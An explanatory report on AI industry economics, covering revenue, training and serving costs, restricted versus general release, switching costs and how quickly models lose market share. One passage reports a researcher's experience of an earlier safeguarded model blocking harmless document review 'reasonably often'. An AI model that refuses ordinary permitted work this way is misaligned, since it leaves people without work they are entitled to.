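# Why AI developers compete for users, and when they hold models back

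## What does it mean to release an AI model, and who pays for it?

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn a request into text, code or images. The companies that train these models are called developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Moonshot in China are among the best known. After training, the model is a file on the developer's machines, and the developer has to decide who else may use it. For some years, developers usually offered their models to anyone who could pay, and let a great many people use them for free. Making a model available to any customer or member of the public is called general release.

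In April 2026 Anthropic departed from that practice by offering Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced computer security abilities, only to selected institutions and companies. In *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?*, Tanabe (2026) suggested that the supply of AI might split into models for everyone and models restricted by user and by purpose. Restricting a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, turns away paying customers. How much this hurts the developer depends on how it earns money and what it has already spent.

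### How developers earn money

OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their revenue from subscriptions and fees for metered use. A subscription lets a person or a company's staff use a chatbot and related tools for a fixed fee.

Metered use mostly runs through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests to a model on the developer's machines and receive answers. The developer charges by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word. Prices for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a late-2026 successor to the model of April, start at $8 per million tokens the customer sends and $40 per million tokens the model writes. Summarizing a 10,000-token report in 2,000 tokens therefore costs 16 cents. A program that works on a large body of code for hours, reading five million tokens and writing half a million, costs $60.

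Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from business use of this sort. On October 26, 2026, the company filed a prospectus for a sale of shares. Citing the prospectus, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that businesses paying by consumption brought in about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of the year. Subscriptions and everything else brought in the remaining $3.2 billion or so. In 2023, Anthropic's first year of commercial sales, its revenue was $41 million, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*.

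Developers also sell through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent out computing power and storage to other businesses and resell AI models to the same customers. Sales through their marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*. The 48% overlaps with the usage fees above, since customers can pay those fees through a marketplace. The cloud company keeps a share of each sale, and developers differ in how they account for it. Anthropic counts the customer's whole bill as revenue and the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue, while a company that counted only its own receipts would report $80. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's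 revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives revenue of more than $65 billion a year for Anthropic and more than $40 billion for OpenAI, but these figures are not directly comparable because OpenAI treats some of these sales differently.

Advertising is the newest source of income, and OpenAI sells it while Anthropic does not. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), advertisements help pay for the free version of ChatGPT. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, gave that figure just after the Cyber Monday sales of November 30. An annualised figure projects a recent period's sales over a full year, so a shopping holiday inflates it. Before the holiday season, the figure was $2 billion. At either figure, advertising is still well under a tenth of OpenAI's income.

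### What a model costs

The developer first trains the model, which involves running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It also pays for the research and failed attempts that led up to the final run. These costs are the same however many people later use the model.

Serving the model is a separate expense. Once a company has written a word processor, it can supply another copy for almost nothing, but a language model has to run again for every request. The chips pass the customer's text through the model's parameters, then repeat much of that work for each token of the answer. More use therefore requires more chips and electricity. A developer's serving capacity is the computing power it has for answering users' requests.

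A simple formula holds both costs. Let F be the cost of training, p the price of a million tokens, c the cost of serving them, and Q the number of millions sold. Then

profit = (p − c) × Q − F.

Ordinary software has a c close to zero. An AI model's c is significant, but at Anthropic it is now small compared with the price. Kahn puts the company's cost of serving tokens to customers at $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. That cost rose 135% in a year, while revenue rose about 1,300%. The cloud companies' share and salaries still have to come out of the remaining 85 cents. Even so, most of what a customer pays is available to cover F, and a developer with fewer customers has to cover the same F from a smaller Q.

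F can only be estimated. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the half-year. Subtracting the $2.4 billion for serving leaves about $6.5 billion for training, research and the rest. Kahn puts computing for research and development alone at $9.7 billion, which is more than the reported total and so presumably covers other things as well. On either figure, Anthropic spends far more on making models than on running them for customers.

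Anthropic's revenue quickly overtook its computing costs. Lorica calculates that the company took in about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing in early 2025, and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) puts revenue for that quarter at $11.6 billion and computing costs, including training, at $5.6 billion. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter, the only one in the results it disclosed, but an operating loss of $693 million over the first half of 2026.

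Developers also have to book serving capacity years ahead. Tully counts seven Anthropic contracts worth a total of $630 billion, about 70% of which ($441 billion) is non-cancellable. Other tallies are higher, depending on which leases they include. Customers have made no comparable commitment. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and according to Kahn, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver as of June 2026.

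These commitments complicate the formula because Anthropic pays the same for chips it has already rented whether they are busy or idle. While it has spare capacity, one more answer adds very little cost, and leaving a chip idle wastes the rent. Once every chip is busy, serving one customer means turning another away or taking chips from research, which changes the case for wide release.

### The forms of release, from narrowest to widest

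A developer can make a model available in at least six ways. The narrowest is internal-only use, where the company's own staff run the model, for instance to write code or do research, and nobody outside can buy access. *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 essay about what outside safety researchers can use, reported that as of late June developers' most powerful models were not for sale to the public.

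The next option is to release the model to named partners, organisations that the developer chooses. Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing, its scheme for early access to Mythos, which it extended in 2026 to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

In a release to verified users, the developer sets conditions and anyone who thinks they meet them can apply. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 this way. Security teams apply through one programme and life scientists through another, and Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default to check for misuse. In the rest of this report, "restricted access" means release to either named partners or verified users.

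General release with limits opens the model to everyone but blocks or weakens its answers in areas the developer considers dangerous. Claude Fable 5.2 is a current example. Anthropic sells it to any customer, with safeguards that limit its answers to risky requests in fields such as computer security and biology. Anthropic also sells the same underlying model, as Mythos 5.2, to vetted organisations that need its abilities in those fields. Whether the model counts as released therefore depends on which version is meant.

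The two forms are nearly the same product for much ordinary work. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific tasks carried out by computer, and attributes the difference to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The company lists scores only for Mythos on its tests of computer security and protein design. Safeguards also catch harmless requests, which average scores can hide. A researcher at the institute Forethought wrote, in the discussion below *Model access for third-parties*, that an earlier version of Fable had blocked their work "reasonably often" over about five days, although they were only reviewing documents and thinking through questions of strategy. That is one person's experience of an older version, but a paying customer whose harmless requests are blocked may well try a competitor.

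Few frontier models are now released to everyone without such limits, since Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve some computer-security abilities for approved users. The closest current examples are models that a cloud company has downloaded from another developer and runs on its own machines. Together AI, an American firm, sells access to many such models, generally with no barrier beyond any refusals the original developer trained into them. Selling to anyone is also risky, because the seller often learns who the customer was only afterwards. Lorica notes that even at Anthropic, 5% to 7% of recent revenue came from customers the company later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms.

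The widest form of release is open weights, where the developer publishes the model's parameters and anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. Moonshot does this with its Kimi models. Users pay for the computing, and the developer earns nothing from copies that other people run unless its licence provides for a fee. The developer also permanently gives up the control it has over API users, whose accounts it can close, because it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have saved. Users with modest skill can retrain a downloaded model until it no longer refuses anything.

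### Withholding, delaying and limiting

*Model access for third-parties* distinguishes three things people mean when they say a company is "holding back" a model. The developer may never sell the model outside the company, or sell it only to a few partners. It may use the model internally before selling it. Or it may sell the model immediately, but with safeguards that do not apply to its own staff. High prices and usage caps can have a similar effect without any policy of restriction, because a generally available model may still be too expensive to use at scale.

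Withholding a model is the most expensive choice, because the developer has paid for training and must cover the expense with money from other products or investors. The essay's author gave a chance of perhaps 10% that the Mythos generation would be the last that almost anybody could buy. A reader asked how developers could keep their revenue growing exponentially if that happened. The author replied that they might spread existing models more widely, show stronger ones privately to investors, take government money or move into other lines of business. Anthropic has since put Fable 5.2 on general release, the outcome the author had thought more likely.

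Delaying a release postpones income and may lose some of it to rivals. The best-known early experiment with delay was in 2019, when OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 but at first published only a small version, citing the danger of misuse. It released larger versions in steps and the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. General release then became the norm, and the gap between a developer's best internal model and its best public one was often only weeks. *Model access for third-parties* expects that gap to settle at three to six months, and argues that the same delay matters more as progress speeds up. It uses a forecast for February 2029 in which the newest internal model multiplies the pace of software research by 84, and a model three months older by only 9. If progress did accelerate that much, a short delay would be almost equivalent to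 withholding the model. But the acceleration may never happen, and the numbers are guesses that the author thinks overstate the gap for most outside users.

Limiting particular abilities is the cheapest of these choices, at least when dangerous requests are a small part of demand. Anthropic can sell Fable 5.2 to a bank that wants help with its accounts and lose nothing by blocking requests for attack code, which the bank would never have sent. It does lose income from the blocked requests and from customers driven away by mistaken blocks, but it can recover some of it by selling Mythos 5.2 to the security teams and laboratories that pass its checks.

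## Why do AI developers want as many users as possible?

By early December 2026, more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week and more than 100 million paid for it, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item relaying a Bloomberg report. OpenAI had planned to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but it was still slightly short in late July 2026, according to Hess's *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (2026). Growth then sped up. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with Adam Fry, who leads the consumer version of ChatGPT, reports a gain of 200 million weekly users in two months. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Monthly counts include people who open an app once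 and don't return, so a billion monthly users is a smaller achievement than a billion weekly users.

About eleven in twelve ChatGPT users pay nothing, though each question they ask costs OpenAI money to answer. Developers also price some paid plans too low to cover the cost of heavy use. They accept these costs because they expect a large user base to bring them more than today's fees.

### Paying for the next model

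The plainest reason to want customers is to spread the fixed cost of training, a point that Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* makes about AI systems in general. In the notation of the earlier formula, a developer breaks even when it has sold

Q = F / (p − c)

million tokens. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, sells for an average of $10 per million tokens and costs $1.50 per million to serve. The developer must then sell about 118 trillion tokens. For scale, OpenRouter, an online marketplace that passes customers' requests to models from many developers, handled about 58 trillion tokens in one week of July 2026. That estimate comes from Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Our imaginary developer would need two weeks of the whole marketplace's traffic.

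By the day of release, though, the billion dollars is already spent, whatever the developer does next. Another paying customer is worth having because $8.50 is left over from each million tokens they use. A free user costs $1.50 per million tokens and brings in nothing unless they look at advertisements or later subscribe.

The $8.50 is also not guaranteed. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) describes two possible markets. If customers regard models as interchangeable, developers undercut one another until the price falls to the cost of serving, and no number of users will repay the cost of training. If customers prefer particular models, developers can charge more than the cost of serving. Prices suggest that both descriptions are true at different times in a model's life. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the lowest price for a model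 as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. But the average price customers paid per token barely moved, because they kept switching to better models. A large user base therefore repays the cost of training only while the model is better than its cheap substitutes.

Investors pay for much of the training before customers do, and growth helps persuade them to invest. In July 2026 Moonshot was reportedly seeking a stock market listing at a value of about $30 billion, roughly a hundred times its annual recurring revenue of $300 million. Investors would pay that much only if they expected the company to gain many more customers.

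User numbers alone do not seem to be enough to attract investors, however. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, listed pricing power, gross margins, business model and profitability as Anthropic's reasons for going public before OpenAI. Anthropic has far fewer users than ChatGPT, but it reports higher revenue than OpenAI. Investors value free users mainly for the revenue they are expected to bring in later, and that expectation can be wrong.

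### Learning from use

Users also give developers a record of which responses worked. When a programmer asks a model to repair some code, rejects its first attempt, edits the second and then runs the tests, the developer can learn from each step. Taboga counts these conversations, corrections and signs of satisfaction among the assets that rivals cannot buy, since they come only from serving customers. This data matters more as developers rely on reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score for the result. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, a June 2026 essay from a newsletter on technology business, calls real-world use the most powerful tool available to a leading developer.

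Stratechery sees this as a major reason OpenAI and Anthropic discount their subscriptions so heavily. Its figures come from a test that SemiAnalysis published on June 10, 2026. According to the original post, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*, the firm bought one of each company's subscription plans and ran long coding tasks until it hit the weekly limits. Many people believed a $200 monthly plan could yield about $2,000 of tokens at API prices. SemiAnalysis put the limit at about $8,000 for Claude and $14,000 for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

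These figures are theoretical maximums, as TechSpot explains. They value tokens at API prices, which are well above the cost of producing them. At Anthropic's average serving cost of about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, $8,000 of Claude tokens would cost the company $1,200. The actual cost is probably lower, because the average already includes tokens sold at a discount. A subscriber who used the whole allowance would still very likely cost Anthropic more than $200, while the fee from one who used less than about $1,300 of tokens would cover the cost of serving them.

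Most people presumably stay well below the maximum. Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* gives the example of a programmer who describes himself as a moderately heavy user. He paid each company $100 a month and in 30 days used $1,199.79 worth of tokens from Anthropic and $980.37 worth from OpenAI.

The same discounts would make sense even if the data were worthless. Willison observes that large companies now pay API prices, so a cheap plan may work as advertising, because programmers learn the tool at their own expense and then ask for it at work. OpenAI has made its offer more generous. *Codex Pricing* lists Codex as part of OpenAI's Plus, Pro, Business, Edu and Enterprise plans, and a version of the page shows that OpenAI raised the Pro plan's allowance from five times that of Plus to ten or twenty times.

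There is little public evidence on how much having more users improves a model. Contracts often limit what a developer may learn from its business customers. When Anthropic released the first Fable model, it began to keep all customers' data for 30 days, including that of companies whose data it had previously promised not to keep. It said that it would not train on the data. Stratechery suspects that Anthropic eventually will, but this is a guess about the company's motives.

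Customers can also try to keep the learning for themselves. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, advises companies to build their own tests and training environments from their work, so they can replace the underlying model without losing what it has learned about the business. Microsoft has an interest in this because it sells a platform that offers many developers' models. Microsoft's *Enterprise AI transformation relies on the end-to-end platform* describes its customers as "becoming multi-model".

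OpenAI's history fits the theory poorly. It has had the most users in the industry since 2022, yet Stratechery says it had lost its lead by mid-2026. A model may learn less about difficult work from a billion people asking for recipes and travel plans than from a much smaller number of engineers. Taboga leaves open how long the advantage lasts, partly because rivals can train on a model's answers and so recover some of what its developer learned.

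### Owning the product that people open

When a developer sells only through an API, other companies build its models into products such as accounting programs and code editors. The people who use those products may not know whose model is running inside them, and the companies can quickly switch to another developer. Stratechery argues that once computing power is no longer scarce, most of the profit will go to whoever owns the "user touchpoint", the product that a person opens to get work done. It therefore expects OpenAI and Anthropic to compete with the software companies that now buy their models.

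People already use ChatGPT for some of what they used to do elsewhere, such as searching the web. According to ClawBeat, it handles about 20% as many search-like queries as Google, counting each time a question leads ChatGPT to search the web. Having these users also lets OpenAI sell advertisements, which it could not place inside another company's accounting software.

Supplying models to other businesses already pays well, as Anthropic's income from metered use shows, while the profits from being the touchpoint with users are still mostly predicted. Many of the businesses that pay Anthropic for this use build their own products on Claude, and a developer that competes with its customers gives them a reason to buy from someone else.

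Companies can also reach users by owning the place where people look first, or by paying for it. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, according to documents from the US government's antitrust case against Google. Google and Microsoft can put their AI assistants into phones, browsers and office programs that they control. OpenAI and Anthropic have to negotiate for a place in such products or persuade people to install something new.

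In January 2026 Apple and Google jointly announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Gemini and would help run Siri, Apple's assistant. The agreement put Google's technology on a great many phones, but only as a supplier. Users see Apple's name, and Apple can look for another supplier when the agreement ends.

Cloud marketplaces offer developers a similar bargain for reaching business customers. SemiAnalysis describes how Amazon charges Anthropic fees and in return gives it access to Amazon's customers and computing capacity. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through such marketplaces, so it depends heavily on firms that can offer a rival's model on the same page. Default placement evidently helps, but a sufficiently popular product can do without it. ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of people before OpenAI controlled any phone, browser or office suite.

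### Do customers stay?

Cheap plans and distribution fees make more sense if customers find it hard to leave. Economists use the term "switching cost" for what a customer must spend or give up to change providers, and Taboga lists several for AI. Users can't easily transfer their past conversations, or what a chatbot has learned about their preferences, to another service. A company that uses a coding agent has set the agent's permissions and connected it to the systems that test and publish the company's software. Its staff have also written prompts and internal tests to suit one model's behavior.

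Customers stay with expensive models. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding test, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Fradkin found that use of the Google model grew quickly on OpenRouter but stayed below Claude's. When Claude 3.7 first appeared, it mainly replaced the previous Claude and had no obvious effect on the use of other companies' models. Demirer and colleagues, whose larger study replaces Fradkin's, found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores. Yet open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose only to 45% in August 2025 and fell back to 25% by December.

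But OpenRouter is designed to make switching models easy. Customers can often send their next request to a different company by changing one name in a program. If they still keep paying more for a model, they probably prefer it for reasons the tests don't measure, such as its style, reliability or reputation. A developer has to earn that preference again with each release. In 2025, Anthropic's share of OpenRouter tokens peaked at about half early in the year, Google led by midyear, and xAI took share from both after a release in late August. Already having the most users did not keep any of them in the lead.

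Surveys suggest that most large companies use more than one AI supplier. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that 81% of chief information officers were using or testing at least three families of models, up from 68% a year earlier. In data published by the investment firm a16z on about 1,000 medium-sized and large companies, around 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic, so at least 40% must have used both. In a May 2025 survey of 323 business leaders, summarized by Harvard D3, most also reported using several services.

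These surveys count a company that is trying out a model the same as one that relies on it. Demirer and colleagues measured actual use with records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but in most of those firms a single model still accounted for more than 90% of use. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that the firms were experimenting. Azure offered few widely used models other than OpenAI's at the time, so many of these firms were probably choosing between two OpenAI models.

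A typical business customer thus has one main model and some experience with others. It has already done part of what switching would require, but it still needs a reason to switch.

### What happened when Kimi K3 arrived

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot gave customers such a reason with Kimi K3, a model whose weights it planned to publish. K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of ability. Running those tests cost 29% less with K3 than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 57% less than with Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Taboga, although K3 wrote answers less than half as fast as either model. Within days, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it had too few chips to serve them. Many people were evidently willing to try a new supplier immediately.

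Taboga's estimates for OpenRouter show how far use had already moved. The table counts only closed models from the four leading American developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Four US developers (trillions) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

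K3 cannot have caused much of this fall, since it was released only days before the last week began, and cheaper models had been gaining share for months. Use of the American developers' models nearly tripled in the same half-year that their share collapsed. Share of tokens also differs from share of revenue, because a customer may use billions of cheap tokens for work that would never have justified an expensive model.

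Some customers did leave. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, and saved several million dollars. A company that buys tokens through an API, has its own engineers and faces a bill of that size can evidently overcome its switching costs. Switching would be much harder for a hospital that needs its supplier to accept legal responsibility for patient data, and might be for an office worker whose assistant is connected to email and calendars. OpenRouter's customers mostly resemble Lindy, so other customers probably switch less freely than they do.

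Investors seem to have drawn a similar distinction. In the three days around K3's release, shares in Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers with similar products and little else to sell, fell by 35% and 17%, while contracts tracking the expected value of Anthropic and OpenAI fell by 2% and 5%. Taboga warns that other news also moved markets on those days, including a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran.

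### When is it worth cutting the price to keep a customer?

If customers get better at using a model as they work with it, a developer might charge less now so that they use it more and become harder for a rival to win over. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) work out when this pays.

Their model has three companies and two periods. An established developer sells access to an AI model. A deployer, such as a company that makes a coding assistant, adapts it into a product. In the second period, another developer enters with a competing AI model, and the deployer decides whether to switch.

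The established developer first chooses a fee w, which can be high or low, and a level of openness η. Openness here means the information, tools and rights that help a deployer adapt the model, not who may use it, so a low η is not restricted access in the sense of this report. Openness can hurt the developer because the deployer can later reuse some of the same materials to adapt a rival's model.

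The deployer earns θ for each unit of use and pays w. To reach a level of use Q in the first period, it must spend aQ²/(1 + η) on adaptation, where a measures how hard the work is. Its most profitable choice is

Q₁ = (1 + η)(θ − w) / 2a.

A lower fee and greater openness both increase use. In the second period, experience divides the cost of adapting the established developer's model by 1 + kQ₁. The number k measures how strongly the deployer learns from use, counting only the learning that is of no help with another company's model. The published materials divide the cost of adapting the newcomer's model by 1 + η. Both developers then charge the low fee and open their models fully, since there is no later period to protect, and the deployer stays if

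kQ₁ ≥ η.

Experience with the old model must be worth at least as much as the help its developer has given to the new model.

The developer has three sensible strategies. It can Harvest, charging the high fee with full openness to earn as much as possible immediately, and let the deployer leave. It can Defend, charging the high fee but publishing less to make switching harder. Or it can Dominate, charging the low fee so that the deployer uses the model heavily and gains enough experience to stay, even though the developer publishes a good deal. The table shows the developer's profit over both periods, using Xu and colleagues' illustrative values (θ = 5, a = 1, fees of 2.5 or 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5).

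| Learning strength k | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Fee and openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **7.81** | 6.79 | 5.08 | 2.5 and 1.50 |
| 0.21 | 7.81 | **8.05** | 7.46 | 2.5 and 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | **9.00** | 0.5 and 1.29 |

When learning is weak, the developer could keep the deployer only by publishing almost nothing, which would reduce use and income in the first period. It earns more by collecting the first-period income and letting the deployer leave. Once the strength of learning, k, passes about 0.19, the second-period income is worth protecting, so the developer becomes much less open. Above about 0.24, each additional unit of use builds so much experience that the developer gains by cutting its first-period fee by four-fifths. First-period use is then 5.1 units, compared with 3.1 under Harvest.

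The cheap subscriptions of 2026 look like Dominate. Xu and colleagues caution that a low price and loyal customers can also result from a better product or from marketing, and nobody has measured k. Their model assumes that AI models are about equally able and leaves out the cost of serving, which matters a great deal to a developer whose chips are all busy. In an extension, the deployer can carry some of its experience over to the rival's model, which makes it harder for the established developer to keep that deployer. Nadella in effect advises companies to make their experience transferable in this way. The movement of API customers in 2026 suggests that k is low for them, or at least too low to outweigh a large price difference.

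### Giving the weights away

Developers can also win users by publishing a model's weights. Anyone can then try the model without a contract, change it, and keep running it if the developer raises its prices or closes. In July 2026 a coalition of developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations argued in an open letter that open weights help customers avoid depending on one supplier. By August, the model-sharing site Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 published variants of Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

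Alibaba earns money from Qwen by renting out the computers that run it. Taboga compares this with the history of free software. Microsoft at first fought the free operating system Linux and later made money by running it for customers in its cloud. A company that controls something scarce, such as computing capacity or the relationship with the customer, gains when the things used alongside it become cheap. Nvidia, for example, publishes its own models and sells the chips they run on.

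Publishing a model also lets competitors host it. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of companies selling access to models on OpenRouter grew from 27 to 90 during 2025, mostly through companies serving open models, and that some models were available from more than twenty companies. Many of these companies can charge less than the original developer because they did not pay to train the model.

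*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain why developers tend to give away their weaker models. It describes a developer that can earn fees by keeping its model closed, or gain reputation and outside improvements by opening it. A weak model attracts few paying customers, so the developer gains by letting other companies adapt and improve it. As the model's initial ability rises, fees become worth more than outside help, and the developer keeps the model closed. Google and OpenAI follow this pattern, publishing smaller models while selling access to their best ones.

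Meta made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025, but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark only through its own applications and an API. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had already written in a July 2025 letter that safety concerns would require the company to be careful about what it chose to open. Meta also had commercial reasons to keep the weights closed. It had no cloud business like Alibaba's to earn money from other people's use of Llama, while rivals could study and build on every version. The model of Qiu and colleagues would predict that Meta would close Muse Spark if it was good enough to sell. Meta could also offer it directly to the people who already used its social networks and messaging services, so it had less need to give the weights away to find users.

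## How much does a late release cost?

Few customers will want a finished model after a year in storage, even though it works as well as ever, because rivals will be selling better ones. In June 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball argued in *35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do* (quoted in Willison 2026) that this makes delay very expensive. Ball wrote that developers recover "a significant fraction" of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after general release, before competition reduces their profit margins, and that "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window" in which they can do it. Ball was arguing against the US government's limits on access to frontier models, and added that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred approved companies. OpenAI hired Ball as head of strategic futures the same month, according to Transformer's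 *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, and the company would benefit if governments accepted the argument.

### How quickly a model loses its share

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured how fast the window closes. OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model handles, and the Internet Archive has saved copies of those figures since 2023. They combined 437 saved copies with data from OpenRouter's own data service to reconstruct the weekly OpenRouter sales of 358 versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. A version is one fixed set of weights, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet count separately. A version's revenue is its tokens multiplied by its list price, and its share is that revenue divided by the revenue of all paid versions.

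They also needed a measure of capability that stayed comparable for nearly three years. Artificial Analysis, whose index ranked Kimi K3, has revised that index repeatedly, so a score from 2024 means something different from the same score in 2026. Zhang and colleagues went back to the results of individual tests and applied an item-response model, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers:

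score = ease of the test + (sharpness of the test × capability of the version) + noise.

A test is sharp if scores on it rise steeply with capability. Versions that were run on both old and new tests make results from different years comparable. Zero on the scale is the capability of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024 that was run on 17 of the 40 tests. One unit is a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the models on sale differ. Zhang and colleagues called a version "frontier" if its capability was in the top tenth of those available when it first appeared.

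Customers take a few weeks to adopt a new version, so the measurement starts in its fourth week. Twelve weeks later, the median frontier version had lost half its revenue share. It had lost three quarters after twenty weeks and 96% after a year. A constant rate of decline fitted to 62 frontier versions is 0.070 log points a week, which means that the share falls by about 7% each week (e^(−0.070) ≈ 0.93).

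OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% fewer dollars than at the start, even though its share had shrunk. But that figure excludes versions that developers had already withdrawn, and OpenRouter grew faster than the developers' total revenue. If OpenRouter had grown only as fast as the largest developers, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

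### Who takes the lost share

Newer versions from rival developers took 84% of the share that frontier versions lost in their first year, and the developer's own newer versions took 14%. If customers prefer to stay with one developer when they upgrade, the second figure rises to 36%, while the rivals' figure falls only to 79%. (These add up to more than 100% because the calculation also finds that the old version gained some appeal of its own, which offset part of the loss.)

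Price cuts on older models explain almost none of the decline. Developers changed a version's list price in only 3.5% of weeks, and they raised prices on heavily used versions about as often as they cut them. On OpenRouter, an ageing model loses customers while its price mostly stays the same, whereas Ball expected competition to reduce margins. GPT-4o's share of revenue rose to 18% but was under 1% a year after launch. Over its life it faced 74 rival releases of similar or greater capability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of all revenue in early 2025, but four weeks after Anthropic released Claude 3.7, it had about a quarter of that share.

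The figure of four fifths depends on an assumption, because comparing sales before and after each rival release does not work. Comparable releases came so often that Zhang and colleagues found few months without one, and in those months the average share fell almost as much (0.24 log points) as after a release (0.26). They therefore tracked which versions gained share each week, assuming that models at least 26 weeks old with unchanged prices keep the same appeal. Under that assumption, any fall in those models' combined share must come from better alternatives. With a minimum age anywhere from 12 to 45 weeks, rivals account for 76% to 90% of the decline. At 52 weeks, they account for only 53%, and nearly half of the decline looks like the old version losing appeal by itself. But few models are old enough to meet that cutoff, and none were in the first year of the data.

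The speed of the decline varies greatly with what customers do with the model.

| Use | Share of classified tokens | Weeks for a frontier version's share to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 |
| Technology | 22% | 14 |
| Science | 10% | 15 |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 |
| Translation | 0.9% | no decline |

A coding agent fails when its model fails, so its maker has good reason to switch to a slightly better one. Someone who enjoys a role-play character has less. Zhang and colleagues put this into a formula:

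yearly decline in log points = b × (1 − s) × g.

Here b is how strongly customers respond to capability, s is the version's own share, and g is how fast rivals improve. Across all uses, b is 2.74, so an advantage of one standard deviation multiplies a version's share relative to the others by about fifteen. With g at 1.03 standard deviations a year and s under 2%, the formula gives a decline of 2.78 log points a year, compared with 2.56 from the direct accounting. The formula also fits the separate uses well on average, but it wrongly predicts a clear decline in translation, where customers were still adopting models late in the models' first year. A frontier version's average share of translation rose from 1.6% soon after launch to 3% about nine months later.

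### What a delay costs

The weekly rate gives a rough price for delay. Suppose a version's revenue starts at R a week and declines at a constant rate δ, so that it earns R/δ over its life. If the developer releases it d weeks late, rivals have had d more weeks to improve, and the version starts at the level to which it would already have fallen, R × e^(−δd). The part of lifetime revenue that the developer forgoes is

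1 − e^(−δd).

In a market of constant size, δ is 0.070 a week. If the market grows, its weekly growth rate is subtracted from that figure. OpenRouter's growth of 2.5 log points a year is 0.048 a week, which leaves a net decline of about 0.022 a week.

| Weeks late | Constant market | Market grows 1.5 log points a year | Market grows 2.5 log points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 4% | 2% |
| 4 | 24% | 15% | 8% |
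| 12 | 57% | 39% | 23% |
| 26 | 84% | 66% | 43% |

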